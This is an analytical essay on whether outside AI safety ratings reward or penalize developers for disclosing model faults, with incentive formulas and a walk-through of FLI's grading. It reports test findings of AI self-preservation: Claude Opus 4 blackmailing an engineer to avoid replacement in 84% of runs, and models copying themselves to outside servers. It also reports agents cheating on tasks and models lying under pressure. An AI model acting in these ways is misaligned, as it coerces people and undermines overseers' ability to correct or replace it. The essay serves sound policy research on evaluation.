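# Whether external AI safety ratings reward or penalize developers for disclosed problems

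## Who rates AI developers on safety, and what counts as a disclosed problem

An AI safety rating compares AI developers using grades, percentages or points, and is published by somebody outside those companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) expect such assessments to help regulators, investors, businesses that build on the models, and campaigners. They also cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. If so, how a rater awards marks will influence what developers do, including what they publish.

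Raters cannot compel a developer to hand anything over, so they work mostly from documents that developers write themselves. A company that describes its model's misbehavior in detail gives raters evidence that a less open competitor withholds. It may gain marks for candor or lose marks for the misbehavior, and quite possibly both.

### Four ratings

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published an index since 2024 and now releases two editions a year. The latest, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July. It has 37 indicators grouped into six domains, where an indicator is the smallest item on which a rater collects evidence or awards points. Seven outside experts gave nine companies letter grades in each domain. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

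Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone. He launched it in April 2024 and described it in Stein-Perlman (2024), *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, as unfunded and unaffiliated. He rebuilt it in May 2025 as a scorecard of percentages and, according to a notice on the site, stopped maintaining it in September 2025. In Stein-Perlman (2025), *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, though he told a commenter that the numbers were much better than nothing.

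SaferAI, a France-based nonprofit (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025), rates companies' frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. It first used grades out of 5 and had switched to percentages by July 2025. In a fuller assessment that SaferAI published that December, Stelling and colleagues gave twelve companies scores ranging from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic).

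Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023, scoring developers on 100 indicators. In the third, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 13 companies averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. This was still the current edition when the Brazilian magazine Exame wrote about it in October 2026.

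### What a rating can measure

Raters may assess a developer's practices, such as whether it tests a model before release, who inside the company can stop a launch, and how well it protects the model from theft. They may also assess what the developer publishes, or how often its models deceive users, cheat on tasks or help with something dangerous.

Of these, only the publications are available to anyone online, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index uses only them. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) explains that the index's scores reflect what a company discloses, and that a good model can come with poor disclosure or the reverse.

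A developer's conduct is much harder to observe. SaferAI assesses it through written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. They also note that they check whether a commitment is present, which is easier than judging its quality. FLI supplements the public record with a questionnaire. Five of the nine companies completed the latest one, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. The answers can fill gaps in the public record, but like the commitments, they are self-reported.

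Model behavior is a partial exception, because outsiders can test a model once they have access to it. FLI's panel sees benchmark results alongside the companies' documents. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI opened a public ranking of how well models' safeguards hold up (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). The security company Gray Swan followed in December with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan's own researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and publish every result. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

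These outside test results don't depend on developers disclosing problems, but iAfrica reports that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing. Outside tests of released models also miss earlier versions from training and models that a company uses only internally.

Raters rely mainly on a developer's own publications for much of what they would like to know about conduct and behavior. When a publication doesn't mention a subject, raters usually cannot tell whether the developer looked and found no problem, never looked, or found a problem and left it out.

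### Disclosed problems, propensity findings and incidents

The most important publication is the system card, or model card, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, its risks and any misbehavior the testers observed. Developers differ a good deal in how seriously they take these cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models released in May 2025, is about 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of its predecessor according to *System Card* (Willison, 2025). That same month, Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had both been criticized for publishing cards late or not at all.

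A disclosed problem is a fault in a model, or in the developer's practice, that becomes public because the developer published it. If a journalist or an outside laboratory uncovers the same fault, it is not a disclosed problem, and the developer cannot claim credit for disclosing it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) discloses problems of both sorts. Among the faults of practice, the company admitted accidentally leaving a relevant dataset out of training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were far too ready to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), to the point of planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic restored the dataset, made other changes and judged the issue largely fixed. It also published the conclusions of Apollo Research, an outside group it had hired to test an early version, including Apollo's advice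 against deploying that version. Although Apollo made the finding, it counts as disclosed because Anthropic chose to publish it.

Much of what developers disclose consists of propensity findings, which are test results showing that a model tends to misbehave, for instance by deceiving or cheating, without having caused harm. An incident is an event outside a test's intended limits in which an AI system caused harm or could have. Anthropic draws a similar line in the card. The company describes runs in which the model made unauthorized copies of itself to an outside server in a fictional scenario, and adds that its security should prevent "an actual incident of this kind".

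A developer can more safely stay silent about a propensity finding than about an incident. An incident may leave traces with other people, such as a victim, a service provider or a reporter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, using data from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue with its own definition of the term. A propensity finding exists only because somebody ran a test. If the developer ran it in private and left the result out of the card, an outsider would have to think of a similar test, obtain the model and repeat the work to discover the problem.

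### The blackmail test

The best-known propensity finding in the Claude Opus 4 system card takes up less than a page. Anthropic's testers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon take it offline and replace it with a new system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In many runs, the model threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

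Anthropic reported that the model chose blackmail in 84% of rollouts, or complete runs of the scenario, when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values, but Anthropic gives no number for that version. In this passage, Anthropic also doesn't give the number of runs or the rates for earlier models, saying only that those models chose blackmail less often, but still in a noticeable fraction of cases.

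Anthropic qualified the figure in two ways. First, the testers had built the scenario so that the model could only resort to blackmail or accept its replacement. Anthropic says the model otherwise strongly preferred ethical means, such as sending pleas to the people making the decision. Second, in its overall assessment, the company described such extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit in the final model, though more common than before, and did not consider them a major new risk.

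How much of this reached the public depended on how far people read. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gives the 84% figure but none of the conditions. The writer's first comment is "Yikes", though he then discourages panic. The headline of Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, reads like the report of a real event, but the summary below it says the behavior occurred in a fictional test. Further down, the article calls the set-up "fictional and highly contrived" and credits Anthropic for launching its models with a full safety report, unlike some of its competitors.

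A year later, at a UN conference in July 2026, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sits on FLI's grading panel, warned of AI systems "blackmailing, deceiving, launching nuclear weapons in tests". Axios quotes the remark from a post on X. Russell named no company in that remark and was not grading one, but it suggests that graders remember findings of this kind.

Anthropic says its previous models had the same tendency to a lesser degree, and that the Claude Opus 4 card was its first to include a detailed alignment assessment, meaning a broad search for hidden goals, deception and similar faults. Before May 2025, then, the public record probably contained nothing about this fault for a rater to mark down. The card also covers Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic ran most of these evaluations only on Claude Opus 4. A reader who counted problems per model would find fewer for Claude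 Sonnet 4, partly because Anthropic tested it less.

### The exact question

The question is which of two developers scores higher when both know their models have the same, equally severe problem, but one publishes it and the other publishes nothing about it. The comparison assumes that the companies are alike in everything else the rating covers, and that nobody else reveals the unpublished problem before the raters finish their work.

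The people preparing a company's system card can include or omit a blackmail test result, and they would want to know which choice would give the company a higher safety score. A developer that never ran the test has concealed nothing, but the record lacks a result in that case too. A rater who works from that record will have trouble treating this developer differently from one that omitted its result.

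More open developers do seem to score higher in general, but that is a separate question from whether ratings reward or penalize disclosed problems. In its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave limited disclosure as one cause of the gap between the leading companies and the rest. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic's best grade, a B+, was for information sharing, and the four companies that Axios lists as not having answered the questionnaire also had the four lowest overall scores.

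None of that shows how disclosing a particular fault affects a company's rating. Suppose a rating gave 30 points for general openness and subtracted 2 for every fault a developer admitted. The most open company could easily finish first, yet it would have scored higher had it admitted none of its faults. The ranking also doesn't show why a company leads. Companies that publish a lot may do more safety work, which would give them both more to publish and higher marks for conduct.

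"Open" also causes confusion because it has a second meaning in this field. An open-weight developer lets others download its models and run them on their own machines. Stanford CRFM found that the five open-weight developers in its 2025 edition outscored the eight closed ones on average, yet Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all release weights, landed in the bottom half. Mistral, another open-weight company, complained to Axios that FLI's approach penalizes open-source efforts like its own. That complaint may be valid, but it concerns how a company distributes its models, and a company can release its weights without disclosing what its own tests found.

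## Working out whether disclosure raises or lowers a score

Suppose a developer has tested a new model, found that it resorts to blackmail in a fictional scenario, and has to decide whether to put the result in the system card. The effect on its safety score depends on four quantities:

- t is the credit for disclosure, the marks the developer gains because it published the result.
- h is the deduction for the problem, the marks it loses because of what the result revealed.
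- c is the concealment penalty, the extra marks it loses if it withholds the result and the problem comes out by another route.
- p is the chance that a withheld problem does come out, whether through an outside test, a leak or an incident.

If the developer publishes, its score changes by t − h. If it withholds the result, its score stays the same unless the problem comes out, in which case it loses both h and c. On average, then, silence changes the score by −p(h + c). Publishing is the better choice when

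t − h > −p(h + c)

which rearranges to

p > (h − t) / (h + c).

The fraction on the right is the break-even chance of exposure. If the developer thinks exposure is less likely than that, it can expect a higher score by staying silent. If nobody else could reveal the problem, p is zero and disclosure raises the score only when t is larger than h.

This calculation assumes that the developer cares only about its average score. A company that fears a scandal more than losing a few points would disclose a problem even if the chance of exposure were somewhat lower.

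In an invented case, h is 0.06, t is 0.03 and c is 0.06. Publishing lowers the developer's score by 0.03. If the chance of exposure is 10%, withholding the result lowers the score by 0.012 on average, so the developer does better by withholding. At 50%, withholding lowers it by 0.06 on average, so publishing is better. The break-even chance is 0.03 / 0.12, or 25%, whether the values are in grade points or fractions of the total.

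Changing one or two terms at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Case | t | h | c | Disclosure pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 25% |
| No credit for disclosure | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 50% |
| Credit equal to the deduction | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Problem twice as costly | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 50% |
| Problem four times as costly | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 70% |
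| No concealment penalty | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0 | 50% |
| Concealment penalty doubled | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 17% |
| Neither credit nor penalty | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 100% (never) |

The rows for problems with larger deductions are the most worrying. A rater might well give the same credit for any published finding but deduct more for worse ones. This discourages disclosure most for the gravest findings, which outsiders presumably most need to know about, even though the scoring seems fair.

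Concealment penalties can make up for this only if exposure is reasonably likely. With a 5% chance of exposure and the other terms as in the starting case, the concealment penalty c would have to be 0.54, nine times the deduction for the problem itself, for disclosure to break even. With a 1% chance, it would have to be 49 times the deduction. To apply the penalty, the rater must also establish that the developer knew about the problem and withheld it. If raters can establish this only half the time, the expected penalty halves, and the break-even chance of exposure in the starting case rises from 25% to 33%.

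### How likely is exposure?

The developer has to guess p, which varies greatly with the type of problem. Propensity findings are easier to hide than incidents, although outside testing has narrowed the gap. A company whose released model cheats on ordinary tasks should now expect an outside tester like Gray Swan to measure the cheating. The same fault in a model that the company uses only internally may never become public.

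Exposure can also be partial. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users soon found that it was occasionally deceptive and aggressive, and sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the problems but, according to the paper, never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. Anyone could discover the behavior by using the product, so p was close to 100% for the behavior but far lower for the decisions that caused it.

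Disclosure compares better over several editions of a rating, because an undisclosed problem has more chances to be exposed. A 10% chance of exposure before each edition adds up to about 27% over three editions, which is just enough to make disclosure the better choice in the starting case. This assumes that the developer minds a later penalty as much as an immediate one, and that raters deduct marks for a disclosed problem only once.

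### Giving silence a low score

So far, a developer that says nothing loses marks only if it is found out. A rater could instead deduct marks, call them s, from any developer that has published nothing on the matter. If the developer forfeits those marks whether or not the problem later comes out, the break-even chance becomes

(h − t − s) / (h + c).

In the starting case, a deduction for silence (s) of 0.01 lowers the break-even chance of exposure from 25% to 17%, and an s of 0.02 lowers it to 8%. At 0.03, the credit for disclosure and the deduction for silence together equal the deduction for the problem, so publishing gives a higher expected score than silence however small the chance of exposure.

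A designer should not count the same point twice. If a checklist gives one point for publishing test results and none for leaving them out, that point can count as t or s, but not both.

The advantage of s is that it doesn't depend on a leak or on proof of what the developer knew, but the rater has to notice that something is missing. A rater who asks every company how often its model threatens or deceives people can mark down a blank answer. A rater who only reacts to what each system card contains will have trouble doing this, because a card without a blackmail test looks complete to someone who never thought of blackmail.

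### Why skepticism could force disclosure

In theory, a low enough score for silence could lead developers to disclose nearly everything. For example, five developers might have models with safety levels from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. Each knows its own level and can prove it without effort or expense. The rater gives every silent developer a score equal to the average level of the silent group.

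If nobody publishes, everyone gets the average score of 3. The developers at 4 and 5 would score higher by publishing, so they do. That leaves the developers at 1, 2 and 3, and the score for not publishing falls to 2. The developer at 3 then publishes, which lowers that score to 1.5, so the developer at 2 publishes as well. Only the worst developer has no reason to publish, and the rater can now infer that it belongs at 1. Economists call this process unraveling.

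Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, thought this reasonably obvious where many sellers compete. He found it more remarkable that the argument also applies to a monopolist. His example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples and cannot lie, but he may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. Buyers assume the worst consistent with his statement, so he may as well tell them everything.

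Few people read system cards this way. For the version of the blackmail test where the replacement had different values, Anthropic said only that the rate was higher than 84%. A buyer in Grossman's model would assume it was 100%.

A rater who followed this logic would set s equal to the deduction for the worst problem a developer could have. If that deduction were 0.10, a developer with a problem that carried a 0.06 deduction would score 0.04 higher by admitting it, even with no credit for disclosure and no chance of exposure.

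Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport any. He called the buyer's best attitude "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavorable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Both arguments make the strong assumptions that sellers tell the truth and that disclosing and checking claims costs almost nothing. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. The claim "our model is safe" is more like the promise, while a blackmail rate from a described scenario is more like the orange count, although an outsider would need the same version of the model and the details of the test to check it.

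Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can detect any withholding. He acknowledges that this assumption is extreme, and no rater can verify that a system card reports everything its developer knows.

He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. If the salesman has 50 results and the buyer has time for ten, the salesman shows the ten best, and the buyer assumes only that the other forty are no better than the tenth. Much of the bad news then stays hidden even from a fully skeptical buyer. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that voluntary transparency by AI companies can mislead by revealing only what reflects well on the companies. Anthropic voluntarily included the blackmail test in its card, though, and the press immediately focused on it.

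### When disclosure is costly

Publishing may have drawbacks for a developer beyond the deduction. Staff have to write and check the card, and a detailed account of a test may help competitors. Publishing can also lead to headlines and lawsuits.

In the example of the five developers, suppose each developer loses 0.75 of a level by publishing. Unraveling starts as before, but the developer at 2 now stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 1.25 while silence gives it 1.5. If the loss is 1.25 levels, the developer at 3 stays silent too.

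*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes the main result of a 1983 paper by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia. If disclosure has a fixed cost, a company releases only news that reaches a certain threshold, and the threshold rises with the cost. A rater then can't treat silence as the worst case, because some silent companies have middling results that weren't worth publishing.

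When a developer is deciding whether to publish one result, drawbacks beyond the effect on its score raise the break-even chance of exposure. Suppose the company would give up 0.03 of its score to avoid the extra drawbacks of publishing the blackmail test, and silence avoids all of them. The break-even chance in the starting case then doubles from 25% to 50%. A rater could offset this by raising t or s, but would have to guess how much the company minds the drawbacks.

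Richardson also cites a later result by Verrecchia that, when disclosure has a fixed cost, companies disclose more readily if their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. If this carries over to system cards, a developer would find it easier to leave out an odd conversation that one tester noticed than a rate measured over hundreds of runs.

Disclosure may also do a company less harm as time passes. In slides on the 1983 paper, Christina Zhu suggests that this could help explain why companies report some accounting numbers late. The same may be true of model faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 readily obeyed harmful instructions, but Anthropic had largely fixed the problem by the time it disclosed it, which presumably made the disclosure less damaging.

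### When nobody knows whether the developer looked

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Raters often don't know whether a developer has run a given test.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers' reluctance to release information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, disclosure is free, but investors cannot be sure that the manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example in which a seller's quality test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality when the test finds it and says nothing when the test finds low quality. Buyers cannot tell this silence from an inconclusive result, so they overestimate the low-quality product.

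The size of the effect depends on how many developers run the test. Suppose there are 100 developers, 40% of models have a fault, and developers with faulty models are just as likely to test as the others. Developers that test and find no fault publish the result, and the rest publish nothing.

If half the developers test, 30 publish clean results and 70 stay silent. Of the silent developers, 40 have faulty models, so a rater who knew these numbers would put the chance that a silent developer's model is faulty at 57%. If 90 developers test, only 46 stay silent and the chance is 87%. If ten test, it is 43%, barely higher than the 40% for all developers.

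Suppose a rater deducts 0.06 for a known fault, and deducts from silent developers in proportion to the chance that they have the fault. Each silent developer would then lose about 0.034 when half of all developers test, and 0.052 when 90% do. In both cases, a developer that found a fault loses less by staying silent than by disclosing it, because the rater can't tell it apart from developers that never tested. The rater would also deduct marks from silent developers without the fault, including 30 of the 70 in the first case.

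Before May 2025, a rater who found nothing about blackmail in a system card could reasonably suppose that nobody had tested for it. That assumption becomes less reasonable as more developers run such tests. Raters can find out sooner by asking companies which tests they ran as well as what they found, provided the companies answer truthfully.

### When the audience is too trusting

Raters may also know that silence is suspicious and still not mark it down enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple game to study how people treat silence. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender revealed or on the sender's silence.

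Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information, judging by both their actions and their stated beliefs. If unraveling worked perfectly, receivers would treat silence as the worst possible news, and senders would gain nothing by withholding anything better.

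Suppose again that 90% of developers test for a fault. A well-informed rater would deduct 0.052 for silence, while a rater who treated each silent developer as average would deduct 0.024. If there is no chance of exposure, the first rater could get a developer to admit its fault by offering a credit of 0.01 for disclosure. The second rater would have to offer more than 0.036.

Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback", and AI raters get very little feedback. A grader who wrongly gives a silent company the benefit of the doubt discovers the mistake only if the problem becomes public, perhaps years later, and FLI's panel grades only twice a year. Expert graders may be more suspicious than the players of a simple game, but their task is also harder because they must first notice which results are missing.

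### Deciding whether to test at all

A developer that never runs a test has no result to disclose, and nobody can accuse it of concealing one. A rating can therefore affect which tests developers choose to run.

Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its model has a serious fault, with a deduction of 0.12. The credit for publishing a result, good or bad, is 0.03, the concealment penalty is 0.06, and the chance of exposure is 10%. Silence carries no deduction of its own. The developer has three options:

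- If it tests and publishes whatever it finds, it gains 0.03 for certain and loses 0.12 with a chance of 40%. On average, its score falls by 0.018.
- If it doesn't test, it loses marks only if the fault exists and somebody else finds it. Its score falls by about 0.005 on average. There is no concealment penalty, because it didn't know.
- If it tests and publishes only a clean result, its score rises by about 0.011 on average.

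The last option is the least honest, but it scores best. If a regulator or the developer's own policy requires the developer to publish every result, that option is no longer available, and the developer scores higher by not testing. A requirement to disclose can therefore reduce what anyone knows, unless it comes with a requirement to test.

A deduction for silence helps here, because it also falls on developers that never looked. If g is the chance that the test will find a problem, testing and publishing everything beats not testing when

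t + s > g × h × (1 − p).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is about 0.043, so an s of just over 0.013 would be enough to make testing worthwhile for a developer that has to publish everything. A developer that could conceal a bad result would publish it only if s were over 0.072.

A concealment penalty has the opposite weakness, because it applies only to developers that knew about a problem and so gives them a reason not to look for one. If a rating has this penalty but no credit for disclosure and no deduction for silence, a developer can always get the best score by never testing. A rater who simply counts the problems in each system card also discourages testing, and risks surveillance bias, which means rating the developers that look hardest as the worst because they find the most problems.

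Developers have other reasons to test. They may be able to repair a fault they find before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4's obedience to harmful system prompts. Raters can strengthen that motive by deducting less for repaired faults. If the deduction in the example fell from 0.12 to 0.03 once the developer had fixed the problem, testing and publishing everything would raise its score by 0.018 on average.

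Before a developer can publish a test result, somebody has to write it down, and companies have legal reasons to avoid that. Casper and colleagues argue that without documentation requirements, developers in safety-critical fields have a "perverse incentive" to suppress records of danger. They quote a legal website warning companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible liability in a design, an opposing lawyer can later use the email. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a product-liability case, as a precedent for companies losing in court after discussing risks in internal documents. A developer that took such advice might learn about a fault informally and keep no record of it. If the fault later came out, a rater would have little evidence to justify a penalty for concealment.

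## How the FLI AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

The formulas for the effect of a disclosure need values for t, h, c and s, but FLI publishes none for its index. Its reviewers decide for themselves how much a disclosed problem matters. Following a problem from the system card to the company's overall grade in the July 2026 edition can still give rough estimates.

### From a system card to a grade

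Suppose a developer publishes a system card in May 2026 reporting that its new model often lies to testers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected evidence for the July edition of its index up to June 3, so the card would be in time. FLI's staff prefer companies' own documents to secondary reporting, but they also use investigative journalism to learn about practices that companies haven't disclosed.

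On April 20, FLI also emailed each company a survey of 35 questions. Sixteen are about whistleblowing policies, and most of the others ask about outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices, frameworks and teams. None of these topics concerns faults that a company has found in its models, so the developer has little occasion to mention the lying in its answers.

Staff sort the evidence into six grading sheets, one for each domain. Together, the sheets cover 37 indicators and list the evidence on all nine companies for each one. The result about lying would go in the Risk Assessment sheet, under dangerous capability evaluations, in a row on scheming and misalignment. For the companies with the fullest cards, this row gives the developer's conclusion about the risk, the reasons for that conclusion and the tests the developer ran.

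FLI then sends the sheets to seven outside experts, who are volunteers, according to FLI's summary. They grade only the domains that match their expertise. They give each company one letter grade per domain and may add a short justification, but they don't grade the individual indicators. FLI sets no weights within a domain, so one expert could treat the lying as the most important item on the sheet while another ignores it.

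To keep reviewers consistent, FLI supplies a scale for each domain that describes what an A, B, C, D or F requires. Reviewers grade against these scales rather than on a curve, so all nine companies could fail. FLI converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

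FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. An outsider can see a company's domain grade and some of the reviewers' comments, but cannot tell how much a particular finding raised or lowered the grade.

### Where a disclosure can gain or lose marks

The Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications indicator, in the Information Sharing domain, rewards openness most clearly. It covers a company's commitments to report serious incidents to governments, other developers or the public, as well as the reports it has already published. FLI counts near misses and scheming by models as serious incidents, and considers it best practice to be open about warning signs found during development. The developer with the lying model could therefore earn credit here even though nobody was harmed.

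A card that reports a bad result could also earn credit in the Risk Assessment domain. The Dangerous Capability Evaluations indicator covers whether companies systematically test models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception. A second indicator rewards companies for explaining how their testers brought out the model's full capabilities. A card with a bad result and a detailed account of the test should do well on both.

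Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks from AI and raise them with outside audiences. A company could do well on it if its chief executive gave speeches about the dangers of AI, even if the company disclosed no faults in its own models, so it is less relevant here than its name suggests.

Companies can most clearly lose marks under Major Safety Incidents & Response, a new indicator in the Current Harms domain. It covers publicly reported incidents in which a company's AI products caused serious harm or could have, along with the company's response. Incidents count regardless of who reported them first. One entry describes an AI agent's behavior during a training run at Alibaba, which the company's researchers reported in their own paper. A propensity finding from a deliberate test doesn't obviously belong in this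 record, although a reviewer could still hold one against a company.

FLI also asks whether the company disclosed the harm openly and took corrective action, so a developer that handled an incident well should lose fewer marks. But the domain's grading scale doesn't mention openness. An A requires "no meaningful safety failures", a B allows rare moderate failures, and a D means frequent ones. A reviewer who followed the scale literally would give a developer a lower grade the more failures it admitted.

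Even the Risk Assessment scale mixes the quality of the testing with what the tests found. An A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations and "no serious harm potential". A developer that tested thoroughly and published alarming results could miss the top grade because of those results.

Some deductions don't depend on disclosure. Four of the nine Current Harms indicators are collections of benchmark results. One, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, includes MASK, a test of whether a model can be pressured into lying. On MASK, where lower scores are better, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 9.9 and Mistral Large 3 scored 58.6. The chance of exposure, p, is therefore high for a developer whose model readily lies under pressure, even if its system card omits the subject. The four collections have no obvious equivalent test for blackmail.

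### What the new incident record changed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its first index in December 2024, and the July 2026 edition is the fourth. The mid-2025 edition covered seven companies and used 33 indicators, including eight in Current Harms and six in Information Sharing. For July 2026, FLI kept 35 indicators from the December 2025 edition and added two to Current Harms. The new indicators are the incident record and Military Use of AI, which covers defense work and the safeguards around it.

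The December 2025 edition had no indicator specifically for a company's incident record. FLI presents that indicator as new and mentions no predecessor in the two earlier editions either. The December 2025 edition did include Serious Incident Reporting, which FLI carried over, so a company could earn credit for publishing an account of an incident. Since July 2026, the same account can raise the company's Information Sharing grade and lower its Current Harms grade.

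The change made sense because, without the record, Current Harms consisted of benchmarks and three indicators on fine-tuning, watermarks and privacy, so a company could score well while its products were hurting people. FLI reports that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results. Some of those harms had led to lawsuits, and a company couldn't have avoided the deduction by keeping quiet about them.

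If only the developer knows about an incident, such as an agent that breaks out of its test environment but damages nothing outside the company, the developer loses marks only if it publishes, which gives it an incentive not to. FLI acknowledges that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the extent of harm. They may understate it most for companies that rarely report on themselves.

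### What one disclosure is worth with equal weights

To put rough numbers on this, suppose every reviewer weights all the indicators in a domain equally. The effect of one indicator then depends on how many others share its domain:

| Domain | Indicators | Effect of three grade points on one indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 0.083 |
| Current Harms | 9 | 0.056 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 0.125 |
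| Existential Safety | 4 | 0.125 |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | 0.125 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 0.050 |

The right-hand column shows the change in the overall score. Incident reporting is in the domain with the most indicators, so it counts for less than an indicator in any other domain. In mid-2025, when Information Sharing had six indicators, a three-point change in one of them would have changed the overall score by 0.083.

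Now suppose a developer publishes an account of an incident that nobody else knew about. Reviewers lower their opinion of its incident record from an A to a D, a loss of three points on one of nine indicators. The Current Harms score falls by 0.333, and the overall score falls by a sixth of that, or 0.056. The reviewers also raise their opinion of its incident reporting from a D to an A, which adds 0.3 to the Information Sharing score and 0.050 to the overall score. The developer's overall score ends up about 0.006 lower than if the incident had stayed secret.

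The two effects nearly cancel out, but only because the example gives the developer a lot of credit. If reviewers gave less, the result would change quickly:

| Points gained for incident reporting | Credit (t) | Net effect of publishing | Disclosure pays when the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 | −0.006 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.033 | −0.022 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.017 | −0.039 | 70% |
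| 0 | 0 | −0.056 | 100% (never) |

A single new report seems unlikely to gain a company three points, because the indicator also covers its commitments and past reports. A developer that already deserves an A for incident reporting can gain almost nothing from another report but can still lose marks for the incident, so under these weights the most open companies have the weakest incentive to disclose another problem.

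The last column assumes no concealment penalty. Because FLI asks whether the company disclosed an incident openly, reviewers might lower the grade from a D to an F, removing the one remaining point, if a withheld incident came out. This would make c about 0.019. In the row where the developer gains one point, the break-even chance of exposure would fall from 70% to about 53%.

The calculation is more favorable to propensity findings. A developer that publishes the result of a deliberate test may lose no points in Current Harms. If the published test leads reviewers to score the developer's dangerous capability evaluations three points higher, the developer's overall score rises by 0.083.

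Even these small amounts can change grades. FLI's scorecard is consistent with giving each company the highest letter grade whose value its score reaches. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the scorecard gives it a C (though one passage of the full report says C+). Anthropic scored 2.66, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. A gain of 0.050 would have raised both companies' grades. A loss of 0.056 would have lowered Google DeepMind from a C to a C- and Meta from a D+ to a D. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba.

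Real reviewers don't have to weight the indicators equally, and they probably don't. They also give each domain a single letter grade, and neighboring letters are 0.3 or 0.4 apart. A three-point change on one indicator equals about one step, such as from a B to a B-. A one-point change in Current Harms moves the domain score by only 0.11, so many reviewers might leave the letter unchanged. Small disclosures may therefore have no effect on the grade.

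A reviewer could also consider one incident serious enough to take a full grade point off their grade for the domain. The overall score would fall by 0.167 if every reviewer of that domain did this, or by 0.033 if only one of five did. FLI doesn't state how many reviewers graded each domain.

### How the index treats silence

FLI acknowledges that its evidence is weak. It relies mainly on public information, and because companies control what they disclose, it finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. It also cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports, including those of clean results, are truthful. Independent reviews of the companies' own safety evaluations would help, but FLI found no mention of one for any of the nine flagship models.

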